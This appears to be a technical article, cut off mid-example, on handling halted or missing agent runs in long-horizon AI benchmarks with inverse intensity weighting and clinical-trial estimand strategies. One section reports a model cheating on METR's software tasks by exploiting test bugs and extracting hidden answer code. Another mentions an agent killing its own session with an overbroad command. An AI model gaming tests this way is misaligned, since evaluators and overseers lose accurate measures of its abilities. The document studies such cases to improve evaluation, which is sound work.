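# Inverse intensity weighting for agent runs that end early: informative dropout in long-horizon evaluations

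## How runs go missing, and the idea of weighting

Inverse intensity weighting is a statistical method from medicine for averaging measurements that arrive at irregular times. Patients tend to see a doctor more often when they are unwell, so a plain average over all visits makes them look sicker than they are. The method corrects for this by giving less weight to visits from periods when visits were frequent. Patients also leave studies for good, sometimes because of their health, and statisticians use a related weight to correct for that.

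Evaluations of AI agents have a similar problem. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or place orders over many steps. On tasks that take an hour or more, some runs end early, for example because a server fails or a budget runs out. If those runs would have scored differently from the others, averaging only the completed runs misstates what the agent can do.

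A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no application of inverse intensity weighting to an agent benchmark, so whether it can help there is still an open question. Statisticians worked out its properties for patients and clinic visits, and those results apply to agents only as far as agents' attempts meet the same conditions.

### What a run consists of

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark task to a timed exam. The agent gets a written instruction and an environment, which is a sealed-off computer with the necessary software and files. The benchmark's makers also supply a known-correct solution, test code that grades the result after the agent stops, and limits on processors, memory and time. A program called the harness connects the model to its tools. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from its start to a submission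 or some other ending. Other authors call it a trial, an episode or a rollout.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a figure from research data. The average run took 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and about 89 minutes; the limit was 90 minutes. A grader inspected the files and outputs left in the environment, gave each subtask *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1, and combined the scores into a weighted average, *R* = Σ*w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ*w*ₖ. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95 and another 491 earned partial credit.

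*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) writes the history of a run at step *t* as *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ), the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. The harness's log usually gives an evaluator more than this. In the wide sense, the history is everything logged about the run up to a given moment, including the task, the transcript, any intermediate scores, and the time and tokens used so far.

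### How runs end

A run normally ends when the agent submits, either by calling a "finish" tool or by handing in an answer. The agent may submit before the work is done. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, had 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them the agent called finish with required work still open, and only 219 reached the action limit. An agent that submits with work unfinished has still chosen to end the run, and the evaluator can see the full outcome.

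A halted run is one that ends for any reason other than the agent's own submission. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to assign every run exactly one reason for ending, and its list is a good inventory of what can halt a run. The model may reply with text and call no tool, hit the output limit before taking any action, or write a tool call that the server cannot parse. A detector may stop the run because the model keeps repeating the same action. The run may also exhaust a budget (48 model requests, 64 tool calls or 98,304 output tokens) or reach a time limit, and the server or the harness may fail.

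On long tasks, time and step limits are often the main reason runs end early, but the mix of reasons depends heavily on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, 79 percent of the runs that fell short of the pass mark timed out, 19 percent exited early and 3 percent ended in harness errors. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for 68 percent of failed runs under one harness and 18 percent under another. In an audit of 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online store, Raghu and colleagues counted 163 that finished, 145 that reached the step limit and 192 that ended in parsing errors.

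Crashes can come from outside or from the agent itself. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code ended its own session in 2 of 27 runs by issuing a kill command whose pattern matched its own process. A model may also refuse to continue, a provider's content filter may block a reply, or a person watching may stop the run. Some evaluators stop runs early to save computation. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that does this by predicting how a run will turn out.

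These losses can be large, and they are easy to miscount. Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27 percent of the runs they had collected before analysing failures, because of infrastructure errors. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed in the first round, and the environment treated each failed call as an order of zero and logged a rule violation. A second model had 8 failed calls, all because the account was limited to 20 requests per minute. The first model still had 7 failures in the next round, and in each it had used its whole output budget on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. Only the overlong reasoning reflects how good the model is, but both kinds of failure look like an empty reply unless someone checks the cause.

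Evaluators often handle missing runs with a completed-runs analysis, which discards halted runs and averages over the rest. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and computed their outcome measures from the runs that submitted in time. About 19 percent of the 8,640 runs in their main experiments have no score. They also report the completion rate, which helps because it ranged from 95 percent on an astronomy quiz to 62 percent on predicting how RNA molecules fold. The average score on the RNA task therefore describes a much more selected set of runs than the average on the quiz.

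### Three kinds of missing data

The harm done by analyzing only completed runs depends on why the other runs are missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, who defined "missing at random". Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper does not contain the term "missing completely at random". Later authors have used both terms loosely.

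Data are missing completely at random if the chance of losing a value does not depend on any of the data, seen or unseen. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports what looks like a real case. Around 6 percent of its samples failed. Over 95 percent of the errors came from external infrastructure, such as fetching an access key, and they were clustered in time, with every new run failing for a short while before the failures stopped. The paper concludes that most of these runs failed before the model produced any output. Dropping such runs loses some precision but should not bias the average.

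Data are missing at random, despite the name, when the chance of loss does depend on the data, but only on the part that the evaluator can see. In Seaman and colleagues' notation, let **y** be the complete data and **m** the pattern of what is missing. The condition is

*g*(**m** | **y**) = *g*(**m** | **y**\*) whenever **y** and **y**\* agree on everything that **m** leaves visible.

Put in terms of runs, once the evaluator has taken the observed history into account, the fact that a run stopped carries no further information about the outcome it would have had. (Rubin's own definition asks for this only at the pattern that actually occurred. Weighting needs it for every pattern that could occur, since the weights rest on a model of who stays and who goes.)

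Crashes that strike at random moments do not remove runs completely at random, because longer runs are more exposed to them. Suppose a server has a 1 percent chance of failing in any ten minutes. A ten-minute run survives 99 percent of the time, but a ninety-minute run survives only about 91 percent of the time. If long runs tend to score worse, the surviving runs overstate the agent's performance, and *Propensity Inference* lists this pattern among the errors that would be concerning. But at every moment the risk is the same for all runs still going, whatever they would have scored, and the log shows how long each one had been going. Given that history, a crash gives the evaluator no further information about the run's eventual score.

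Data are missing not at random when, even after accounting for the observed data, whether a run goes missing still depends on its unseen outcome. For example, a supervisor might watch the agent's screen, notice that it is heading for failure, and stop it for a reason that never enters the log. Of two runs with identical logs, the one that was going to fail is then more likely to be stopped. If an automatic monitor had made the same decision from the logged transcript alone, the evaluator could in principle reconstruct the risk of stopping, and the data would be missing at random.

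These labels are assumptions about why data are missing, and people get them wrong. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) groups safety refusals with slow connections and rate limits as failures that are missing completely at random. This is implausible for refusals, which depend on the content of the question. The paper also mentions questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms when it simulates data missing not at random, and that classification seems more accurate.

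Dropout, a term from studies that follow patients over time, is the point after which a patient, or a run, is no longer observed although an outcome could still have occurred. Dropout is informative when its probability depends on the outcome under study. Stefan and Pullenayegum (2025), in *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data*, give the example of a patient who recovers well enough that the clinic tells them not to come back. They distinguish dropout from a competing event, such as death, after which there is no outcome to measure. Informative dropout can still be missing at random. If the clinic bases its decision on the symptom scores in the patient's file, a statistician can use those scores to account for the dropout.

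### Counting the survivors more than once

An invented example illustrates the idea of weighting. An agent makes 100 runs. At step 50, the log records that the main tests already pass in 60 runs and still fail in the other 40. If no run ended early, 48 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 would succeed, so the true success rate is 56 percent.

Now a memory fault kills half of the 40 struggling runs, without regard to how they would have ended. Twenty remain, with about 4 successes among them. A completed-runs analysis finds 52 successes in 80 runs, or 65 percent. But the evaluator can see from the log that half of this kind of run is gone, and can count each survivor of that kind twice:

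(48 + 2 × 4) / (60 + 2 × 20) = 56 / 100.

That recovers the right answer. The weight of 2 is one over the survivors' chance of surviving, which was one half.

Suppose instead that the fault ends only runs that were going to fail. All 8 eventual successes are then among the 20 survivors. The completed-runs figure is 56 out of 80, or 70 percent, and counting each survivor twice gives 64 percent. Weighting helps, but the estimate is still 8 points too high, and the error can't be detected from the log.

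*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows something like this with real model outputs, though not with agents. It compares a selected set, the outputs with correct answers, with the full set of outputs. Each selected output is weighted by one over its estimated chance of selection, given the number of steps in the problem. This closed 23 percent of the gap between the two sets, or 34 percent with a more flexible estimate, so the number of steps evidently explained only part of the selection.

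Weighting also requires that some of the struggling runs survive. If the fault ends all 40 of them, none are left to count double. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, meaning that every history that occurs must have some chance of remaining under observation. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their agent five times, which gives a rough idea of how often positivity could fail. On the RNA task, 72 percent of configurations finished in some of the five runs but not in others, and 6.7 percent never finished, so weighting could not make up for their missing results.

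The published method most similar to the medical one is PROBE, from Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*. PROBE predicts an upper bound on how many interactions an agent will need to complete a task. Running every task up to its bound is expensive, so in the experiments PROBE runs each task up to the bound with a known probability π and otherwise does not run it at all. If the agent has not completed the task by the bound, that miss counts with weight 1/π. Because the evaluators make this random selection themselves, they know the probabilities exactly, and the selection cannot depend on the hidden outcome. Crashes and refusals are not randomized this way, so an evaluator has to estimate their probabilities from the logs.

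### Uneven measurement and dropout

The name "inverse intensity weighting" tends to obscure the difference between two problems that need different weights. One is uneven measurement. A patient who comes in weekly during a flare-up and monthly otherwise contributes about four times as many visits per month during flare-ups. The intensity weight is one over the relative visit rate given the history, so each flare-up visit counts a quarter as much as an ordinary one.

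The intensity weight does not solve the other problem, dropout. It rebalances the visits of patients who are still in the study, but after a patient leaves, there are no more visits to reweight, and the intensity weight does not give similar patients who stayed more weight to make up for the loss. Stefan and Pullenayegum show that estimates using only intensity weights can be biased when dropout depends on the outcome. They multiply the intensity weight by a second weight, the inverse of the estimated probability that a patient with that history is still in the study. If that probability is 0.8, the second weight makes the patient's visit count 1.25 times as much.

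Agent evaluations can have both problems. A harness might run the tests every time the agent saves its work, and the agent might save more often when it is making progress. An average over all the intermediate scores would then overrepresent the periods when the agent was doing well, which the intensity weight can correct. But the graders used by Buchanan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues run once, after the agent has stopped. Each run has a single final score, so there is no uneven schedule to correct and only the dropout weight applies.

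## Which halted runs have a missing outcome and which have simply failed

Before weighting any runs, evaluators have to define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. For an agent benchmark, that definition has to include a rule for how halted runs count, because the same run can be a failure under one rule and have a missing outcome under another.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs with a limit of 90 minutes each. It submits its work in 70 runs, and 50 of those pass. Another 20 runs reach the limit, and 2 of those leave files that pass the tests. Server crashes wipe out the remaining 10.

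If the question is how often the agent succeeds within 90 minutes on this system, counting crashes as failures, the answer is 52 percent and no outcome is missing. If the question is how often it would succeed within 90 minutes on a server that never crashed, the timeouts keep their recorded outcomes, but the 10 crashed runs have missing outcomes. The answer for these 100 runs is then between 52 and 62 percent, and a dropout weight might help estimate where in that range it falls. If the question is how often the agent would succeed with no time limit, 18 of the timeouts have missing outcomes too, and a weight can't help with those because no run continues past the limit. The success rate among completed runs is 50 out of 70, or 71 percent, which doesn't answer any of these questions.

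The choice of budget alone can change the result a great deal. Buchanan and colleagues compared harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With GPT-5.4, two harnesses differed by 20 percentage points under the standard time limit, and the gap closed when the agents got more time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. Both sets of scores are valid, but a slow harness lowers the score under the standard limit, while with more time the score depends more on whether the agent can do the task at all.

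A limit can also be so tight that a failure is not evidence about the agent. In the previous version of Terminal-Bench, the known-correct solution or the test code sometimes hit the memory or disk limit. Buchanan and colleagues raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the correct solution and the tests needed. Without that margin, "success within this budget" is still a well-defined estimand, but few people would want to estimate it.

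### Five strategies from clinical trials

Clinical trials have the same difficulty, because a patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die before the final measurement. The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators. The addendum defines an intercurrent event as something that happens after treatment starts and affects either the meaning or the existence of the measurements.

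ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. Stopping the drug is an intercurrent event, and the trial's designers have to decide in advance what it means for the question they are asking. If patients stop coming to the clinic, the trial may lack data needed to answer that question, and statisticians have to deal with the gap in the analysis. The same unrecorded measurement can count as missing data for one estimand and be irrelevant to another.

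ICH defines five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and a study may use different ones for different events. It wrote them for studies of patients, so the agent counterparts are analogies.

The treatment policy strategy uses the outcome regardless of whether the event occurred. A trial would still measure a patient's breathing at week 12, even if the patient stopped taking the drug at week 6. For agents, this strategy fits interruptions that leave a result to grade. *When Agents Fail* (2026) applies such a rule by counting a correct result as an official success even if the backend later exits abnormally. The paper also has a stricter category of "clean" runs, which excludes runs that end this way.

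Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) point out in *The estimands framework* that the treatment policy strategy describes routine use only if the event also happens in routine use. If an evaluator's test servers are much less reliable than the ones customers will have, a score that includes the servers' failures describes conditions customers won't face.

The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, usually by counting it as a failure. This is common in agent benchmarks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, counts API errors, errors in running the tests and other system errors as unsuccessful attempts. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, counts timeouts and crashes as failures, on the grounds that this is conservative.

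That is true of one model's score, which the rule can only lower, but not of comparisons between models, because an unreliable server lowers the score of whichever model runs on it. Kahan and colleagues advise against the composite strategy for events that affect only one treatment group. A rate limit on one provider's account is a close parallel.

Sometimes the rule for counting unscored runs makes little difference. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written instructions called skills help agents, 78 of 9,396 runs had no score and counted as zero. In 72 of these, a shell command had exceeded its own time limit. Unscored runs made up 0.6 percent of runs without skills and 1.0 percent of runs with them. The share of solved runs differed by 16 points between the two groups, so no way of counting the unscored runs could overturn the result.

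The hypothetical strategy defines the estimand as the outcome that would have occurred without the event. An example is "success had the machine not crashed", which dropout weights are used to estimate. Kahan and colleagues include inverse probability weighting among the methods for this strategy, along with multiple imputation, which fills in missing values from a statistical model. All these methods rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with the study's own data.

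Kahan and colleagues also ask researchers to specify how the event would have been avoided. This is easy for a crash, where the server would have kept working, but much harder for a refusal, because an evaluator could reword the prompt, switch off the provider's content filter or train the model not to refuse. Each of these could produce a different success rate, so "success had the model not refused" is not a definite quantity until the evaluator specifies which change is meant.

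The while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happened before the event. For an agent run, this means measuring partial progress up to the point where the run stopped. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses EnterpriseArena, a simulator in which an agent manages the finances of a lending business for up to 132 months. A run that ends in bankruptcy can still have a positive score because the score is an average over time.

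This can make an agent that collapses early look better than it is. Kahan and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If patients get worse over time and a drug makes them quit sooner, the drug looks good only because its measurements come from earlier, healthier months. ICH therefore recommends reporting when the events occurred. *Procedural Graphs* does something similar, reporting the share of runs that survived all 132 months and the shares that reached months 32, 59 and 112, one for each of the simulator's three economic crises.

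The principal stratum strategy changes the population instead of the outcome. It can limit the question to patients who would not experience the event under either treatment. For two agents, the equivalent is the tasks that both would finish, which differs from the runs that each did finish. If only one agent times out on hard tasks, its completed runs are mostly on easy tasks, and comparing the two agents' averages over completed runs is unfair to the other agent. Discarding runs is safe when the agent has no influence on the event, as when a server fails before the model has produced anything.

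Evaluators have an advantage over doctors here because they can give both agents the same task as often as they like. But an agent may finish a task on one attempt and not on another. Zhu and colleagues accidentally ran 11 episodes of AGIBenchmark twice with the same random seed. Three pairs ran on the same rented machine both times and matched token for token. The other eight ran under two different versions of a graphics driver and all diverged, and in three of them the reason for ending also changed. A realistic stratum would therefore have to consist of tasks that both agents finish nearly every time, which would probably exclude many of the long tasks evaluators care about most.

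### When there is no later outcome

If a patient in an asthma trial dies at week 6, the breathing test planned for week 12 has no result. Statisticians call this truncation by death. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* contrasts it with a living patient failing to fill in a questionnaire, where the answers exist and a statistician can sensibly try to estimate them. Because a death leaves nothing to estimate, the trial's designers have to account for deaths when they define the estimand, the quantity the trial is meant to estimate.

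Comparing only the survivors in each group is often misleading. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a hypothetical trial of surgery for severe knee arthritis, where surgery raises the risk of death and the outcome is knee pain after a year. If frail patients are more likely to die after surgery and also tend to have more pain, the patients who survive surgery will be less frail on average than the survivors in the other group, and would report less pain even if the operation did nothing for their knees. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes a common alternative, which is to compare treatments within the principal stratum of people who would survive under either one.

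*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents on running a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The grade is the cash on hand at the end, and the simulation stops if cash falls below zero. Agents often went bankrupt before the end, and only three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had a best run that finished above the starting balance. Bankruptcy is like death in this respect, because a company that goes bankrupt on day 200 has no cash balance on day 500.

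Averaging only over surviving runs can make a reckless agent look better than a careful one. In an invented example, the reckless agent goes bankrupt in eight of ten runs and ends the other two with $3 million each, while the careful agent ends all ten with $1.1 million each. Among survivors, the reckless agent's average is almost three times the careful agent's. If bankruptcies count as zero, the reckless agent's average falls to $0.6 million, well below the careful agent's $1.1 million.

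The composite strategy suits bankruptcy better than dropout weighting does, because a weighted average of the surviving runs would describe companies that can't go bankrupt. ICH gives death as perhaps the clearest example of where the composite strategy is needed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) takes this approach. It had eighteen models each make five attempts at running an online business for a simulated year, and it kept the attempts that ended in bankruptcy in the average.

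The analogy with death is limited, though. Kahan and colleagues note that researchers usually can't specify how a patient would have avoided dying, but a simulator's designers decide when bankruptcy ends a run. *CEO-Bench* ends the run as soon as cash is negative, while *E-Commerce Bench* waits for the tenth consecutive day with a negative bank balance. An evaluator could give every bankrupt company a loan, let the simulation continue and observe the cash balance on day 500. That would be a real outcome, but of an easier test, in which running out of money doesn't end the run.

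When a run halts because its environment was destroyed, whether the outcome is missing depends on the cause. An agent that deletes the database it was supposed to repair has failed, and there is no missing outcome to recover. If the cloud provider shuts down the machine halfway through, the agent might have repaired the database had the machine kept running, so the outcome is missing under the estimand "success had the machine not crashed".

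A run with a missing outcome and a run that failed may both appear in the log as a container that stopped responding. ICH recommends planning in advance to record why data are missing, and gives the example of a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" who actually quit because the drug wasn't working. A harness that records only "error" similarly loses the reason the run stopped.

### What evaluators do now

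Many evaluators make these choices by accepting their software's default settings. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a good example because its defaults are clearly documented. Inspect's term for a single test item is a sample. Its defaults for handling a sample differ between errors, limits, refusals and unusable grades.

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that when a run reaches a limit on time, tokens, messages, turns or cost, Inspect grades whatever the agent has produced by then, nearly always as incorrect. Reaching a limit is not an error, and grading the run this way matches the estimand "success within this budget".

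Evaluators can also choose between a time limit, which counts every minute, and a working limit, which leaves out time spent waiting for a connection to the model or retrying requests that the provider rejected. Using a working limit therefore comes close to measuring how the agent would do if the provider always answered promptly. That is a hypothetical estimand, and it needs no weights because the delays don't use up the agent's budget. UK AISI recommends setting a time limit as well, since a sample can run much longer than its working limit.

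Errors are a different matter. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. An evaluator can choose to tolerate errors, and Inspect then leaves the failed samples ungraded and out of the average. In effect this is a completed-runs analysis, and an evaluator can end up with one without having decided on it. A further option, score_on_error, makes Inspect grade the partial work that existed when the error struck. (Inspect can also restart failed samples, which brings problems of its own.)

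An example in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* shows how the reported accuracy can change even when the agent does exactly the same things. One sample is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in an error, and one has a grade that the software can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the error happened while the agent was working and the evaluator has chosen to grade partial work, an incorrect partial result lowers the accuracy to 1/3.

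By default, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error. The sample continues, and Inspect grades whatever the agent produces. The option fail_on_refusal turns refusals into errors. An agent with 45 successes, 45 ordinary failures and 10 refusals that leave nothing of value scores 45 percent under the default. If the evaluator turns the option on and tolerates errors, the refusals are excluded and the score rises to 50 percent. UK AISI's *Options* warns that if the evaluator does not tolerate errors, the first refusal ends the whole evaluation.

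Inspect marks an answer incorrect if it can't find the required format in the tested model's output. But if a second model does the grading and its verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the sample unscored and excludes it from the average. Excluding it seems right, because the grader's mistake isn't evidence about the agent.

The summary can hide missing grades. If an evaluator runs a sample twice, and one attempt is correct while the other has no readable grade, Inspect's default averaging gives the sample a perfect score and reports zero unscored samples. The missing grade shows up only in the records of the individual attempts.

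Zhu and colleagues wrote down the main outcome and denominators for AGIBenchmark on November 13, 2026, eight days before the first official run. Fifteen models then made 1,080 runs, of which 823 ended in a submission. The other 257 were halted, 23 of them by the limit on output tokens. Zhu and colleagues graded all 257 from the state the agent had left and kept them in the denominator. They treat a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure, not a missing value. Analyzing only the completed runs would have discarded 24 percent of the data.

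Zhu and colleagues had a separate rule for infrastructure failures. They planned to repeat an affected run once and, if it still had no usable result, to report the benchmark's figures twice, once counting the run as a failure and once as a success. They never had to, because all 1,080 runs had a gradable outcome.

They also raised the output limits before the official runs, because in trial runs those limits had cut off successful work by models that reason at length. They based the time limits on the slowest model, and no run reached them.

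Whether a halted run is a failure or a missing outcome still depends heavily on the estimand, as one of their models illustrates. The smallest Nemotron model, with 4 billion parameters, reached no goals in its 72 runs. Sixty of them ended because the model wrote a tool call in a format that the server software did not recognize. Zhu and colleagues counted these runs as failures but acknowledged that they mostly measure the model's compatibility with the server. The failures are real for someone who plans to use the model on that server, but the 60 outcomes are missing for someone who wants to know what the model could do on a compatible one.

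### Three time horizons for one model

The widest gap between counting rules comes from runs that nobody halted. In June 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR reports a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

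GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for such runs:

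| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure is a composite strategy. It estimates the length of task the model will complete within the rules, given its actual tendency to break them. This is a sensible measure for someone deciding whether to give the model a job, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because some of the cheating runs might have succeeded without cheating.

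Counting cheating as success resembles the treatment policy strategy, because the test result stands however the model obtained it. The estimate then counts any way of passing the tests, including copying the answer, so it is a poor measure of how well the model writes software. It is also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Discarding the cheating runs amounts to a completed-runs analysis. The aim is presumably to learn how the model would do if it didn't cheat, but the remaining runs can show that only if they resemble the runs that METR removed. For several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, no runs remained, so positivity fails. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

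METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Unlike in crashed or timed-out runs, the model had finished its attempts in these runs and METR had the results. The outcomes became "missing" only when METR disqualified them. ICH separates data that researchers failed to collect from data that they collected and chose not to use, and the discarded runs belong in the second group. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who wants the no-cheating estimate could reword the instructions and rerun the long tasks. This would give the hypothetical estimand a definite meaning, and if the model then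 cheated less, it would also produce runs without cheating on the tasks that now have none.

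## How inverse intensity weighting works

Some estimands concern a whole period. A doctor may want to know how severe an illness is on average over a year, and an evaluator may want to know how good an agent's work is after one hour, two hours and so on. Both need repeated measurements, and the times when these are taken may not be typical of the period.

In clinic records, the timing of visits often depends on the patient's health. Buzkova, Brown and John-Stewart found in 2010 that ignoring the timing of visits roughly doubled the estimated prevalence of pneumonia in a study of HIV-positive mothers, who were more likely to come between scheduled visits when they were unwell.

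Lin, Scharfstein and Rosenheck (2004), in *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular, outcome‐dependent follow‐up*, proposed weighting each measurement by one over the intensity of visits. James Robins and colleagues had earlier proposed weights for dropout in studies with regular visits, and Lin and colleagues extended that idea to visits at any time. Buzkova and Lumley (2005), in *Longitudinal Data Analysis for Generalized Linear Models under Irregular, Biased Sampling*, made the method simpler to compute and allowed the explanatory variables to change over time.

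### A model for the visits

The method uses one model for the outcome and another for the visits. For patient *i*, let *Y*ᵢ(*t*) be the outcome at time *t*, whether or not anyone measures it. The outcome model relates *Y*ᵢ(*t*) to variables *X*ᵢ(*t*), such as the treatment or the time since the study began. *N*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of visits up to time *t*, and d*N*ᵢ(*t*) equals 1 at the moment of a visit and 0 otherwise.

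The intensity is the expected number of visits per unit of time, given the patient's current features. Buzkova and Lumley assume that it has the form

λᵢ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) exp(γ*Z*ᵢ(*t*)).

The baseline rate λ₀(*t*) is the same for everyone and can rise and fall freely over time. *Z*ᵢ(*t*) contains the features that predict visits, such as the last recorded symptom score, and γ measures how strongly each feature raises or lowers the rate.

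In *Irregular Assessment Times in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pullenayegum and Scharfstein fit such a model to STAR\*D, a trial of depression treatments. Around day 15, the visit rate for patients on the drug sertraline rose by about 4 percent for each point their last symptom score was above their starting score. A patient who was five points worse would therefore visit about 1.04⁵ = 1.22 times as often as a similar patient with no change. The weight is one over that number, so each of the sicker patient's visits counts 0.82 times as much as one of the other patient's.

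Buzkova and Lumley illustrate the difference between *X* and *Z* with a study of air pollution and lung function. People having an asthma attack go to the doctor more often and also have worse lung function, so asthma attacks belong in *Z*. If the researchers put them in *X*, they would be estimating the effect of pollution among people with the same asthma status rather than its effect on the general public. In an evaluation, *X* might identify the agent and the time elapsed, while *Z* could include the last score and the number of failing tests.

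### Why dividing by the intensity removes the bias

Let μᵢ(*t*; β) be the average outcome that the model predicts from *X*ᵢ(*t*), where β contains the unknown quantities of interest. For common models such as linear and logistic regression, Buzkova and Lumley estimate β by solving

Σᵢ ∫ *X*ᵢ(*t*) [*Y*ᵢ(*t*) − μᵢ(*t*; β)] *w*ᵢ(*t*) d*N*ᵢ(*t*) = 0, with *w*ᵢ(*t*) = *h*(*X*ᵢ(*t*)) / exp(γ*Z*ᵢ(*t*)).

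Because d*N* is zero except at visits, the integral is a sum over visits. If the outcome model contains only a single average, the solution is the weighted mean of the recorded outcomes, Σ*wY* / Σ*w*. The function *h* affects only precision, so it can be set to 1 for now.

The method requires that, among patients who have the same *Z*(*t*) and are still in the study, the chance of a visit at time *t* does not depend on the outcome at that time. Pullenayegum and Scharfstein call this "assessment at random". It is the counterpart of missing at random for measurements at irregular times.

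Consider a short interval d*t*. Under the condition, the expected number of visits in it is exp(γ*Z*) λ₀(*t*) d*t*, whatever the value of *Y*. Without weights, the expected contribution to the sum is

*X* (*Y* − μ) exp(γ*Z*) λ₀(*t*) d*t*.

If sicker patients visit more, exp(γ*Z*) is large just when *Y* is worse than average. The errors on the two sides of the average then don't cancel, and the solution moves toward the sicker patients. With the weight, the contribution becomes

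*X* (*Y* − μ) × [1 / exp(γ*Z*)] × exp(γ*Z*) λ₀(*t*) d*t* = *X* (*Y* − μ) λ₀(*t*) d*t*.

The weights cancel the part of the rate that differs between patients. Since μ is the true average of *Y* for a given *X*, what remains averages to zero, so the equation has the right solution in large samples. This also requires that dropout carry no information about the outcome, an assumption that Stefan and Pullenayegum relax with their second weight.

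The function *h* keeps the weights from varying more than necessary. Buzkova and Lumley fit a second visit model that uses only *X* and set *h* to the relative rate it predicts. Suppose one agent always checks its score twice as often as another, and the outcome model already distinguishes the two agents. Then *h* and exp(γ*Z*) both double, and the weight stays the same. If *Z* contains nothing beyond *X*, every weight equals 1. The proof still works because *h* depends only on *X*, so it multiplies errors that already average to zero.

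Leaving λ₀(*t*) out of the weight avoids the smoothing that Lin and colleagues needed to estimate it, but is harmless only if the outcome model describes how the average changes over time. Suppose all runs average 0.2 in their first hour and 0.6 in their second, and in every run the agent checks its score once in the first hour and three times in the second. The rates are the same across runs, so all the weights are equal and a single overall mean is 0.5, while the average over the two hours is 0.4. An evaluator who wants the average over the two hours should either estimate each hour separately or divide by the full intensity, including λ₀(*t*).

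In simulations, where they knew the true value, Buzkova and Lumley found that the unweighted estimate was systematically too high. Their weighted 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94 to 96 percent of the time, even with only 20 people.

The difference was smaller with real data. Both papers analyzed a trial in which 460 homeless veterans with psychiatric or addiction disorders received housing vouchers with case management, case management alone, or standard services. Interviewers planned to see them every three months, but the veterans often missed interviews and came at other times. With weights, Buzkova and Lumley estimated that vouchers multiplied the odds of being homeless by 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Their unweighted estimate corresponds to 0.46, well inside that interval.

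One likely reason for the small change is that recent homelessness barely predicted visits, with an estimated effect on the visit rate about the size of its standard error. The voucher group visited noticeably more often, but the outcome model already included the treatment, so that difference needed no correction.

### When an agent chooses when to check its score

If an agent can run the scorer at any time, each score check corresponds to a clinic visit. The method requires a benchmark log that records every score, when it was obtained, and the events that led up to each check, so a log of only the best or final score is not enough.

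Here is an invented example. In half of the runs the agent chooses a good approach at the start, and its work would score 0.8 at any moment. In these runs it checks its score four times an hour. In the other half it chooses a poor approach, its work would score 0.2, and it checks once an hour. The transcript shows which approach the agent chose. In an average hour, a pair of runs, one of each kind, produces five recorded scores, and their raw mean is

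(4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68.

The good runs check four times as often, so each of their scores gets a weight of ¼:

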